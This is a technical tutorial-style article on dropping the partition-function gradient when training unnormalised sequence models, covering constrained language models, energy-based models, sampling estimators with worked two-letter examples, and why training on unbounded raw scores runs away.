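# Dropping the partition-function gradient when training unnormalised sequence models

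## The unnormalised likelihood and the term it leaves out

A sequence model is a function that takes a string of symbols, such as the words of a sentence or the bases of a stretch of DNA, and returns a number for how plausible that string is. In a language model, these numbers are probabilities, so they add up to one over all possible strings. Unnormalised sequence models instead return non-negative scores that need not add up to one. To turn these scores into probabilities, we divide each one by the sum of the scores of all possible strings. This sum is called the partition function, or normaliser, and is written Z.

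Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probabilistic model, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that training can change) to make the observed data as probable as possible. In an unnormalised model, the probability of a string is its raw score divided by Z, the sum of the scores of all possible strings. Z changes with the parameters, and there are usually far too many strings to compute it. Some methods therefore leave Z out and increase only the raw score of the data. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains workflows of language models this way. In some settings this produces the same model as maximum likelihood, and in others it produces a quite different one.

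### Normalising one token at a time

An ordinary language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts them from left to right. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one for the event that the string ends there. A softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by their total, makes these probabilities sum to one. The probability of the whole string is then a product, which Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, write out with the end-of-string event as its last factor:

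p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) × p(end | x₁…xₙ)

If the distribution at each step is normalised, the distribution over whole sequences is too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out. For strings of exactly two letters from {a, b}, p(aa) + p(ab) = p(a) × [p(a | a) + p(b | a)] = p(a), and similarly p(ba) + p(bb) = p(b), so the probabilities of the four strings sum to p(a) + p(b) = 1.

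A score for the whole string can't be normalised one token at a time, so its total has to come from one large sum. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the two cases to repaying a debt in instalments or in one balloon payment. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of 20 tokens, normalising token by token takes 20 sums of 50,000 terms each, while normalising over whole strings takes a single sum of about 10⁹⁴ terms.

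*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit one-to-one correspondence between left-to-right models and models that score whole sequences, so the two descriptions are interchangeable in principle. But computing a next-token probability from a whole-sequence score is difficult in practice because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, which is the same kind of sum as Z.

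### Three kinds of unnormalised model

A constrained language model gives a string its ordinary probability if the string obeys a stated rule and a score of zero if it does not, so the scores no longer sum to one. The rule may be that the output must parse as an arithmetic expression. It may also be less visible, such as a requirement that text be divided into tokens the way it is in the training data. Vieira and colleagues point out that a short text such as "Hello, world" can be divided into tokens in hundreds of ways, and that the model spreads some probability over all of them even though the training data only ever contain one.

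For a constrained language model, Z is the valid mass, which is the total probability that the underlying model gives to outputs that obey the rule. The underlying model's probabilities sum to one and the rule only excludes strings, so Z is at most one at every parameter setting. Models with this property are called sub-normalised, and a parameter setting with valid mass exactly one is called fully compliant.

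Dividing by Z preserves the relative probabilities of the valid strings. Blocking forbidden tokens at each step and renormalising the rest takes less computation but changes those relative probabilities. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns equal probability to all three-bit strings, with a rule that only strings containing exactly one 1 are valid. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. Blocking bit by bit gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the procedure splits the first bit evenly although two valid strings begin with 0 and only one begins with 1.

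Multiplying normalised models together, or raising one to a power, also gives scores that no longer sum to one. The product p₁(x)p₂(x) favours strings that are likely under both models. The power p(x)^α, with α above one, sharpens a model by favouring strings that were already likely. Neither operation can give a string a score higher than its original probability, so these models are sub-normalised too.

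Token-by-token renormalisation again gives a different distribution from normalising over whole strings, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves for powers. Sharpening each token separately divides p(x)^α by a product of per-step normalisers that generally varies from string to string, whereas the power distribution divides it by the same Z for every string. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the power distribution therefore favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while token-by-token sharpening favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

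In the least constrained kind, a neural network reads the whole string and outputs one unrestricted number, which is exponentiated to give a positive score. Researchers usually write the score as exp(−E(x)), call E the energy, and call these models energy-based. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, require only that the partition function Z be finite and greater than zero for the probabilities to exist, so Z need not be below one or near any other value. When the model takes an input, such as a question to answer, Z also varies with the input.

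### A two-letter example

We can check all of this by hand with a set of strings small enough to list. Suppose every string has two letters from {a, b}, a rule forbids bb, and the data consist of aa, ab and ba in equal shares.

Model A draws both letters independently, each time choosing b with probability q. It has one parameter, and its valid mass is everything except the probability of bb, so Z = 1 − q². With q = 1/4 the numbers are:

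| String | Score under Model A | Score at q = 1/4 | Probability after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (1 − q)² | 9/16 | 3/5 |
| ab | (1 − q)q | 3/16 | 1/5 |
| ba | q(1 − q) | 3/16 | 1/5 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 − q² | 15/16 | 1 |

(Blocking letter by letter would give ba a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/5, since after a first b the only permitted letter is a.)

Model B lets the second letter depend on the first. It has three parameters: r, the probability that the first letter is b; u, the probability of b after an a; and v, the probability of b after a b. The scores of aa, ab and ba are (1 − r)(1 − u), (1 − r)u and r(1 − v), and Z = 1 − rv. Model B is fully compliant whenever v = 0, whatever the values of r and u. Model A is fully compliant only at q = 0, where it always produces aa.

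### The gradient of the log-likelihood

Write s(x) for the score of a string x and p(x) = s(x)/Z for its probability. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step along it. Training works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the division by Z into a subtraction:

log p(x) = log s(x) − log Z

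∇ log p(x) = ∇ log s(x) − ∇ log Z

The first term on the right needs only the training string. The second is the partition-function gradient. By the chain rule it equals ∇Z/Z, and because Z is a sum of scores, its gradient is the sum of their gradients:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) × Σ ∇s(y)

Here y runs over all strings with a non-zero score. The chain rule applied in the other direction replaces ∇s(y) with s(y) ∇ log s(y), and s(y)/Z is just p(y):

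∇ log Z = Σ (s(y)/Z) ∇ log s(y) = Σ p(y) ∇ log s(y)

The partition-function gradient is the average gradient of the log score over strings drawn from the model. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) derives this the same way for continuous data, with integrals in place of sums.

The data term raises the scores of the observed strings, while the partition-function term lowers the score of each string in proportion to its probability under the current model. The parameters stop changing when the average gradient of the score is the same over the data as over the model's distribution.

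Gutmann (2022), in *Pen & Paper Exercises in Machine Learning*, gives an example with two variables, each −1 or 1, and the score exp(θx₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂). The four possible scores sum to Z = 2e^(−θ) + e^(θ+2) + e^(θ−2). The three observations are (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so x₁x₂ averages −1/3 over the data. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which the slope of log Z equals this average, which is close to −1. Without log Z, the slope of the average log-likelihood would be −1/3 at every θ, so it would have no maximum.

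In an ordinary language model, the partition function Z is one for all parameters, so its gradient is zero and dropping it changes nothing. The softmax already pushes down competing strings, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. A constrained language model keeps most of this effect because its scores still come from a softmax, and the dropped term concerns only the probability mass on strings that break the rule. A free score has no softmax, so only the partition-function gradient pushes down competing strings.

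The formula holds for model A at q = 1/4. The slope of log s with respect to q is −8/3 for aa and 8/3 for each of ab and ba. Weighted by the model's probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, these slopes average −8/15. Differentiating log(1 − q²) gives −2q/(1 − q²), which is also −8/15. Over the data, where each string has weight 1/3, the slopes average 8/9. The full gradient is therefore 8/9 + 8/15, or about 1.42, compared with 0.89 without the partition-function term. Both gradients point towards a larger q, but the truncated one is weaker because it ignores the reduction in Z when a larger q moves probability onto bb.

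### What the shortcut maximises

Moving log Z to the other side of the first equation gives the identity on which everything else about the shortcut depends:

log unnormalised likelihood = log normalised likelihood + log Z

The unnormalised likelihood is the score the model gives the data, and dividing it by the partition function Z gives the normalised likelihood, which is a true probability. The log score therefore equals the normalised log-likelihood plus log Z. For Model A at q = 1/4, averaged over the three data strings and in natural logarithms, this is −1.308 = −1.243 − 0.065. Because the identity holds at every parameter setting, a method that maximises the raw score rewards a large Z as well as a high normalised likelihood.

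The effect of that bonus depends on the model. In a constrained language model, log Z is at most zero and reaches zero at full compliance with the rule, so the bonus rewards compliance. With a free score, the bonus can reward a change that has no effect on the distribution. For example, multiplying every score by ten adds the same constant to every energy, which leaves the distribution unchanged, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. But it raises the log unnormalised likelihood by log 10, or about 2.3.

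Capping the scores does not fix the problem by itself. Another of Gutmann's exercises uses a model of 100 variables with the score exp(−xᵀAx), where the parameter matrix A is constrained so that xᵀAx is never negative and no score can exceed one. Maximising the raw score of the data gives A = 0 whatever the data are, because every configuration then has the maximum score of one.

Vieira and colleagues restate the identity in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the true distribution. If the true distribution satisfies the rule, dividing a constrained language model by its valid mass Z reduces this divergence by exactly −log Z, however good the model was. They also observe that language models are commonly trained and evaluated by scoring a text with the probability of its one standard tokenisation, without dividing by the total probability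 of the standard tokenisations of all texts. Most language models, seen as models of text, are therefore already trained on an unnormalised likelihood, usually with Z close to one.

### Bias, variance and consistency

An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate from data. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate over many fresh samples and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Averaging over a larger sample reduces the variance but does not change a constant bias.

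Using ∇ log s(x) to estimate the full gradient introduces a bias of exactly ∇ log Z, but it avoids sampling strings from the model, which is slow and adds noise.

An estimator is consistent if the distribution it gives at the end of training converges to the true distribution as the data grow without limit. This requires the model to be well-specified, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) also assumes that different parameters always give different distributions, so recovering the distribution also recovers the parameters.

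A biased gradient can still give a consistent estimator. With unlimited data, the full gradient is zero at the true distribution, so the truncated gradient there equals ∇ log Z. If ∇ log Z is also zero, the true distribution is at least a possible stopping point for training. Otherwise, training moves away from the true distribution even when it starts there, and adding data does not correct this.

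Dropping the gradient of the partition function Z is easy to confuse with fixing Z, which means holding it at a known value, usually one, so that its gradient is zero. The softmax does this by construction, and training a self-normalised model keeps Z close to one.

Dai and Du describe an objective in which Z cancels, called ranking noise-contrastive estimation. The model is trained to identify a real example in a group whose other members come from a known noise distribution. The probability of a correct choice is a ratio with Z in both the numerator and the denominator. The objective's gradient keeps a term that lowers the scores of the noise examples, and the method is consistent for a well-specified model.

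Multiplying every score by ten raises the unnormalised likelihood but leaves the ranking objective unchanged. If Z is fixed, this multiplication isn't possible because it would change Z.

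## Why the partition-function gradient is costly and noisy to estimate

For ordinary text, the partition function Z has too many terms to add up one by one. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) scores 40-token continuations of news articles and books by multiplying their probability under a fixed language model by exp(−E), where a second network computes the energy E from the whole text. The vocabulary has 50,096 tokens, so Z has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Z also depends on the 120 tokens before the continuation, so each training example has its own sum.

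The gradient of log Z is an average over strings drawn from the model, so a sample can approximate the full sum. The cost and error then depend on the model and the sampling method. A few models require no sampling.

### Chains, where Z is exact

In a linear-chain model, the score is a product of factors that each involve only two neighbouring symbols. Two partial strings that end in the same symbol can continue in the same ways, with the same factors, so an algorithm can add their scores and use the total in the next step. This form of dynamic programming for chains is called the forward algorithm.

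For Model A with q = 1/4 and the rule that no b may follow a b, we can compute Z one letter at a time by keeping separate totals for allowed strings ending in a and in b. After one letter, the totals are 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b. An a can follow either letter, so its next total is (3/4 + 1/4) × 3/4 = 3/4. A b can follow only an a, so its next total is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The two totals add up to 15/16, the same Z as we got by listing the strings. There are over a million strings of 20 letters, but 19 such steps give Z ≈ 0.36. For 100 letters, Z is about 0.005, because every extra letter is another chance to break the rule.

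With M possible symbols and strings of length T, the forward algorithm takes about TM² operations, and computing the gradient takes about as many again. According to *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010), training repeats this work for every example at each gradient evaluation, and a good batch optimiser often needs fewer than 100 evaluations.

Researchers still train chain models by computing the partition function exactly. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used chains to recover where each character in a story is after every sentence from a language model's internal activations. The longest story has 320 sentences and there are seven possible locations, including "unknown", which makes about 10²⁷⁰ sequences of locations. The forward algorithm sums their scores in about 16,000 operations. For a sequence of length T with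 M possible states, a parallel variant's running time grows with log T instead of T, but with M³ instead of M². In *SynJax* (2023), a software library for structured models, the sequential version was faster and used less memory.

The method works only if partial strings that end in the same symbol are interchangeable. In a neural language model, the next token depends on the whole prefix, so partial strings can't be merged this way. Combining tractable models can also destroy this property. *Products of Hidden Markov Models* (2012) multiplies chain models together. Each factor's probability for a given sequence is easy to compute, but summing their product over all sequences is impractical except in the smallest cases.

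Being able to sample from the set of allowed outputs does not, in general, make the partition function easy to compute. *Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) proves that summing scores over all cycles through subsets of a set of points is NP-hard, even if there is a fast way to draw cycles uniformly at random. This means that no known algorithm computes the sum efficiently in every case.

### Markov chains and contrastive divergence

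The most direct estimate draws N strings y₁, …, y_N from the model and averages:

∇ log Z ≈ (1/N) × Σ ∇ log s(yᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased if the strings come from the model's distribution p, but it can be very noisy. In the two-letter version of Model A at q = 1/4, the slope of log s is −8/3 for aa and 8/3 for ab and ba. A single draw has a standard deviation of 2.6, about five times the size of the true value, −8/15. We would need 2,400 independent draws to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value.

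Independent draws from p are usually unavailable, so the standard approach is a Markov chain, which changes a string step by step so that its distribution approaches p. The simplest version, Gibbs sampling, picks one position and redraws its symbol given all the others. Each redraw takes one evaluation of the score for every possible symbol (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021, *Oops I Took A Gradient*). For Deng and colleagues' model, redrawing each of the 40 tokens once would take about two million passes through a large network, and they rejected Gibbs sampling as too slow.

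Grathwohl and colleagues found a sampler that needs less computation. The scores of most discrete models are smooth functions that are given only discrete inputs, so one gradient with respect to the input approximates the effect of every single-symbol change. The sampler uses these estimates to choose a promising change, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the approximation. Each step takes about twice as much computation as the simplest Gibbs step, but the sampler spends far fewer steps on changes that the chain would not make.

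Successive strings in a chain resemble each other, which adds variance. Suppose each step in the two-letter example picks one of the two letters at random and redraws it under the rule. The variance of a long-run average is then 2.2 times what independent draws would give, so about 5,300 draws are needed instead of 2,400.

Contrastive divergence cuts the cost by stopping early. It starts the chain at a training string, runs k steps (often only one) and uses the result in place of a draw from the model. This introduces a bias, which we can calculate for Model A at q = 1/4:

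| Method | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Partition-function term left out | 0.89 |
| Contrastive divergence, 1 step | 0.89 |
| Contrastive divergence, 2 steps | 1.22 |
| Contrastive divergence, 3 steps | 1.35 |
| Full gradient | 1.42 |

The first two rows tie only because of this value of q. After one step from the data, exactly half of the strings are aa, so the slopes cancel and the estimate of ∇ log Z is zero.

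The bias of contrastive divergence disappears when the model matches the data, because a chain that starts in the model's own distribution stays in it. Model A matches the data at q = 1/2. At that point, the average contrastive divergence gradient is zero for any number of chain steps, while the gradient without the partition-function term is −4/3 and moves q away from 1/2.

*On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the final parameters were close to the maximum likelihood estimate. These results are encouraging, but training is not guaranteed to reach the correct stopping point. *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) lists contrastive divergence among the methods that are not consistent.

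### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws strings from an easier distribution g, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with a weight w = s(y)/g(y). The average weight estimates Z:

Ẑ = (1/N) × Σ s(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ)

In Deng and colleagues' model the natural proposal is the fixed language model, and the weight is then just exp(−E). The estimate is unbiased as long as g can produce every string with a positive score. LLorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, relate its variance to the distance between the two distributions:

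Var(Ẑ)/Z² = (1/N) × Σ (p(y) − g(y))²/g(y)

The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when g equals p, because every weight is then Z, but we don't have such a g. The divergence becomes very large when g rarely produces strings that p often produces.

Training needs log Z, but the logarithm of an unbiased estimate Ẑ is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. For large n, the average shortfall is about v/(2n), where n is the number of draws and v is the chi-squared divergence. Deng and colleagues pair this estimate, written Tₙ, with a second one, (2n − 1)Tₙ − 2(n − 1)Tₙ₋₁, which is too high by about v/(2n) on average. With v = 1 and 100 draws, the two averages lie about 0.005 below and above log Z. The averages bracket log Z only when n is large enough, and a single pair of estimates may not bracket it even then.

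For the gradient, the usual choice is the self-normalised form, which divides by the sum of the weights:

∇ log Z ≈ Σ wᵢ ∇ log s(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it has a bias of order 1/N, where N is the number of draws. It is still consistent, and Llorente and Martino give a bound on its mean squared error that also shrinks as 1/N. The typical random error therefore shrinks only as 1/√N and is much larger than the bias when N is large. The bias matters most when each training step uses few draws.

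### Rejection sampling and valid mass

Rejection sampling produces exact draws from p. It needs a constant c such that s(y) is never more than c × g(y). It draws y from g and keeps it with probability s(y)/(c × g(y)). For a constrained language model, the underlying model serves as g and c is one, so the sampler generates a string, checks it against the rule and discards it if it fails. A fraction Z of the strings pass, so each valid string takes 1/Z draws on average.

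Llorente and Martino describe rejection as a form of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. The importance weights for a constrained language model are also 0 or 1, so rejection and importance sampling coincide. The estimate of Z is the fraction of draws that satisfy the constraint. The self-normalised gradient estimate is an unweighted average over the valid draws, and it is unbiased as long as there is at least one.

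The fraction of valid draws has variance Z(1 − Z)/N, so its standard error relative to Z is √((1 − Z)/(NZ)). With N = 100:

| Valid mass Z | Draws per valid string | Relative standard error of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.7% |
| 15/16 (Model A, q = 1/4) | 1.07 | 2.6% |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000% |

In the last row, none of the 100 draws is valid in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so the estimate of Z is zero and the gradient cannot be estimated. In the remaining case, one draw is valid and the estimate of Z is 10,000 times too large.

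The estimate of ∇ log Z can be noisy even when the estimate of Z is precise. For Model A at q = 1/4, 100 draws determine Z to within 2.6%, but the standard error of the gradient estimate is 0.27, about half the gradient's true size of 0.53. Leaving the term out gives an error of 0.53 at every step, so estimating it reduces the typical error only with more than about 26 draws.

### Is expense a fair reason?

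The compute needed to sample from a constrained language model by rejection depends on its valid mass, the probability that the unconstrained model generates a valid string. If the valid mass is one in a million, estimating the partition-function gradient with plain rejection sampling is impractical. If it is 0.995, almost every generated string is usable, so the objection must be that generating any strings at all is too slow.

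That objection is weaker for methods that already generate strings during training. The workflows that Lin, Peng and colleagues train pass text through several language model calls. The data may contain only the first input and the final output, in which case training has to fill in the steps between, typically by sampling them. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* derives the gradient for models with hidden steps like these as the difference between two averages, one with the output fixed to the observed answer and one with the output free to vary. The second average is the partition-function gradient.

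A run of the workflow sampled without reference to the right answer is a sample for the second average. The fraction of such runs that obey the rule estimates Z with no extra computation, and the runs that obey it estimate ∇ log Z with one gradient computation each. The runs must be sampled from the current parameters or reweighted to correct for the difference. Runs steered towards the known answer do not qualify, because they come from a different distribution.

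In such cases, noise is the better argument for dropping the gradient. Z differs between inputs, so a method that samples eight runs per input has only those eight draws to estimate each input's gradient. In the Model A example, eight draws would give a larger typical error than leaving the term out. But over hundreds of steps, most of the sampling error cancels, while omitting the term pushes the parameters in a consistent direction.

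### Models whose partition function no algorithm can compute

An importance-sampling estimate converges to the partition function Z with enough draws, but Lin and McCarthy prove that for sufficiently expressive models there is no general way to know how many are enough.

They assume that strings can have any length, that Z is finite, and that a computer can score each string in time polynomial in its length. They also assume that the family of models can represent every such scoring function. A transformer with one encoder layer and four decoder layers meets this condition, given unlimited numerical precision and suitable positional encodings.

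The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can settle for all programs. Every binary string of length n starts with a score of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ strings of each length n, so these scores sum to one. For a given program, we then add k to the score of the string that records its complete run until it stops, if such a string exists. We can quickly check whether a string is this record, so every score is easy to compute. But Z is 1 + k if the program stops and 1 if it runs forever, so an algorithm that could compute Z for all these models could solve the halting problem.

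Even a randomised procedure that always finishes cannot guarantee that its average estimate will be within any fixed factor of Z for every model in the family.

To analyse importance sampling, Lin and McCarthy use a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. With k = 1, Z is either 1 or 2, and if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them which it is. So nobody can prove, for any proposal normalised token by token, that the estimate has finite variance. Rejection sampling has the same problem, since nobody can prove that a suitable constant c exists. The variance may still be finite, but a sampler might never draw the one string with the bonus. Its estimates would then settle near 1, with nothing in the sample to show that half of the total could be missing.

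This result does not apply to constrained language models, provided a program can check the constraint. Lin and McCarthy prove that Z is computable whenever no string's score exceeds its probability under some normalised model. The algorithm adds up the scores of strings in order of length until the normalised model's probabilities for the remaining strings total less than a chosen ε. The remaining strings' scores then total less than ε too. The products and powers of language models from the previous section also meet this condition.

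Even when Z is computable, computing it can be slow. If Z is one millionth, ε has to be far smaller than that to give a useful estimate of log Z, and the algorithm may have to add up an enormous number of strings. Limiting the length of strings, as Deng and colleagues do, also makes Z computable. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method whose running time is polynomial in the length can guarantee a good approximation for every expressive model.

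The theorems cover worst cases and idealised networks, so they do not show that such models arise in real training runs. They give reason to distrust general guarantees for free scores, but they do not justify dropping the partition-function gradient when training a constrained language model.

### A bias that training curves did not reveal

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, observed what a small bias in a term of this kind can do. They wanted language models to keep their safety training when someone later fine-tunes them for another purpose. Their method rewards a model for how well it would do after the worst small change to its behaviour, which leads to the objective

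−λ log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(−r/λ) over the model's responses to prompt x

Here r is the reward for a response, and a smaller λ gives more weight to low-reward responses. The model is an ordinary normalised language model, but Z(x) is the normaliser of a reweighted version in which low-reward responses are more likely. Estimating the gradient of Z(x) poses the same problem.

Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate Z(x) from a group of G = 8 responses per prompt. The gradient is then a self-normalised importance-sampling estimate with a bias of order 1/G. They correct it with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate G times, leaving out one response each time:

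corrected log Z = G log Ẑ − ((G − 1)/G) × Σ log Ẑ₋ⱼ

Ẑ₋ⱼ is the estimate without response j. If the bias of log Ẑ is c/G, the bias of each log Ẑ₋ⱼ is c/(G − 1). The formula multiplies log Ẑ by G and subtracts G − 1 times the average of the log Ẑ₋ⱼ, so these biases cancel and leave a bias of order 1/G². The calculation needs no extra responses.

This correction would not transfer directly to a constrained language model with low valid mass, because the weights in a sample can all be zero, whereas the weights exp(−r/λ) are always positive. At Z = 0.17, eight draws contain no valid string about 23% of the time, and log Ẑ is then undefined.

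For the safety experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests and how harmful their answers were. The curves during safety training looked alike with and without the jackknife. After the later fine-tuning, the model trained without the jackknife gave more harmful answers. This comparison appears only as a plot, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

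Their largest numerical result comes from a different experiment, which tests the whole method. Two versions of a mathematics model each scored 73.0% on a standard test. After fine-tuning on code, the score fell to 42.3% for the version trained with the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and to 64.5% for the version trained with the robust objective at λ = 2.

When λ is large, the estimated gradient contains a large term that averages to zero over all possible responses but not over a group of eight. Without a correction to cancel this term, its variance caused training to collapse, and the model produced random tokens.

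The study examines a biased estimate of a log-partition term that is central to its objective, whereas the shortcut omits the term. The study's warning about training curves applies even more strongly to the shortcut. Without the term, the natural quantity to plot is the raw score, which can rise because the model fits the data better or only because Z has grown, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

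## Scores without an upper limit: runaway training and penalties that prevent it

If the scores are unconstrained, the unnormalised likelihood has no maximum. Multiplying every score by ten raises this likelihood without changing the model's distribution, even if that distribution already matches the data exactly.

Suppose the model adds a bias c to every log score, log s. The derivative of log s with respect to c is 1 for every string, so its average is 1 under both the data distribution and the model's distribution. The full gradient is the difference between these averages, which is zero, so maximum likelihood training does not change c. Without the partition-function gradient, only the data average remains, so the gradient is 1 at every step and c grows for as long as training continues.

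A growing bias would eventually overflow the computer's number format, but it would not change the distribution. Other parameters can also grow without limit, and some of them do change the distribution. Suppose the two-letter strings now have no rule, and the log score is c + wn, where n is the number of b's in the string. The data are still aa, ab and ba in equal shares, so n averages 2/3. The normalised likelihood is highest at w = −log 2, where bb has a probability of 1/9. Without log Z, the slope with respect to w is 2/3 everywhere, so w rises without limit. If training starts at w = 0, the probability of bb, which never occurs in the data, rises from 0.25 to 0.78 at w = 2 and 0.91 at w = 3, and it approaches 1 as w keeps growing.

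A more flexible model, with a separate log score for each string, fails differently. The gradient for each log score is that string's share of the data. If the shares are 1/2 for aa and 1/4 each for ab and ba, the log score of aa grows twice as fast as the other two, and the probability of aa tends to one. If the three shares are equal, the three log scores grow at the same rate, and the probability of bb, which is absent from the data, tends to zero. The model then matches the data only if the three scores started out equal, because training never changes their ratios.

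### A Gaussian whose width never stops growing

Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, show the same failure with a single parameter. Their score is an unnormalised Gaussian curve:

s(x) = exp(−x²/(2σ²)), with Z = √(2πσ²)

The parameter σ is the width of the curve. A wider curve gives every observation a higher score, but it also has a larger Z. If x² averages 4 over the data, the average log score is −2/σ², and the two effects compare as follows:

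| Width σ | Average log score | log Z | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.92 | −2.92 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.61 | −2.11 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 2.31 | −2.43 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 3.22 | −3.24 |
| 100 | −0.0002 | 5.52 | −5.52 |

The log-likelihood peaks at σ = 2, the right width for these data. The log score keeps rising towards zero as σ grows, whatever the data. This happens even though no score can exceed one, as in Gutmann's example with 100 variables.

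This kind of runaway can look like convergence. The slope of the average log score is 4/σ³, which is 0.5 at σ = 2 but only 0.004 at σ = 10. With a step size of 0.01, training takes about 1,500 steps to widen the curve from σ = 2 to σ = 4 and about 62,000 steps to widen it from σ = 2 to σ = 10. A plot of the raw score would be almost flat long before σ reached 10.

Gutmann and colleagues also warn that errors in approximating Z can move the maximum. The slope of log Z is 1/σ. If an estimate gave only a fraction f of this slope, training would stop where 4/σ³ = f/σ, at a width of 2/√f. A slope estimate 10% too low gives a width of 2.11, and one 50% too low gives 2.83. Dropping the term corresponds to f = 0, which gives no finite width.

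### Letting training choose Z

Another way to avoid the sum is to replace Z with a free parameter ζ and train it along with the model's other parameters. The loss is then the average of −log s over the data, plus log ζ. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* shows why this fails. The slope of the loss with respect to ζ is 1/ζ, which is always positive, so training pushes ζ towards zero and the loss falls without limit. Because ζ doesn't depend on the other parameters, their gradient is ∇ log s alone, as in the shortcut, and the scores grow without limit.

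The same review describes a repair due to Pihlaja, which adds the ratio of the true Z to the free number:

cost = −(average log s) + log ζ + Z/ζ

The slope of the cost with respect to ζ is now 1/ζ − Z/ζ², which is zero only at ζ = Z. At that point the cost is the ordinary negative log-likelihood plus one, so the best parameters are those of maximum likelihood. For the Gaussian with σ = 2, Z is about 5.01. The two terms that contain ζ add up to 2.61 at ζ = 5.01, to 5.01 at ζ = 1 and to 47.8 at ζ = 0.1. Without the added ratio Z/ζ, the value at ζ = 0.1 would be −2.3, and the cost would keep falling as ζ decreased.

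The formula still contains the true Z, so this method needs an estimate of it, for example from importance sampling. Because the loss uses Z rather than log Z, an unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of the loss, whereas taking the logarithm of the estimate would introduce bias.

### Which architectures collapse

Some models can be trained on the raw score alone. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) studies which ones can. It describes models by their energies, where a low energy means a high score. Its "energy loss" is the energy of the correct answer, so minimising it is the same as maximising that answer's raw score.

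They compared two architectures by training each to learn the function Y = X² from 200 examples with X between −1 and 1. In the first architecture, a neural network G takes X as input, and the energy is |G(X) − Y|. As a function of Y, this energy is a V with fixed slopes, and training can only move the V sideways. Placing the bottom of the V at the correct answer therefore gives every other answer a higher energy. With the energy loss, the energies took the right shape after a few passes through the data.

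This works because Z is constant. The area under exp(−|G(X) − Y|) over all real Y is 2 for any G(X), so the partition-function gradient is zero. Ordinary regression with squared errors works for the same reason, since a Gaussian of fixed width has the same area wherever its centre is. If the width is also learned, Z varies and the failure in the table above returns.

In the second architecture, one network reads X, another reads Y, and the energy is the distance between their outputs. This design can represent several good values of Y for the same X, which the V-shaped energy cannot. But both networks can also produce the same constant output whatever their inputs. The energy is then zero for every pair of X and Y, which minimises the energy loss. LeCun and colleagues observed this in training, where the energy was essentially flat after nine passes through the data.

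The same pair of networks learned the task once the loss also raised the energy of wrong answers. Training took 34 passes with a loss that raises the energy of only the lowest-energy wrong answer. It took 11 passes with the negative log-likelihood, with Z approximated by a sum over 20 evenly spaced values of Y. Each step with the negative log-likelihood needed gradients at 20 points instead of two, although the other loss also has to search for the lowest-energy wrong answer.

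A third design, between these cases, is a classifier that gives each class a centre and uses the squared distance between the network's output and that centre as the energy. If the centres are fixed and distinct, the output can't be close to all of them at once, and LeCun and colleagues prove that the energy loss is safe. If training can move the centres, they may merge, and the energy then becomes zero for every class.

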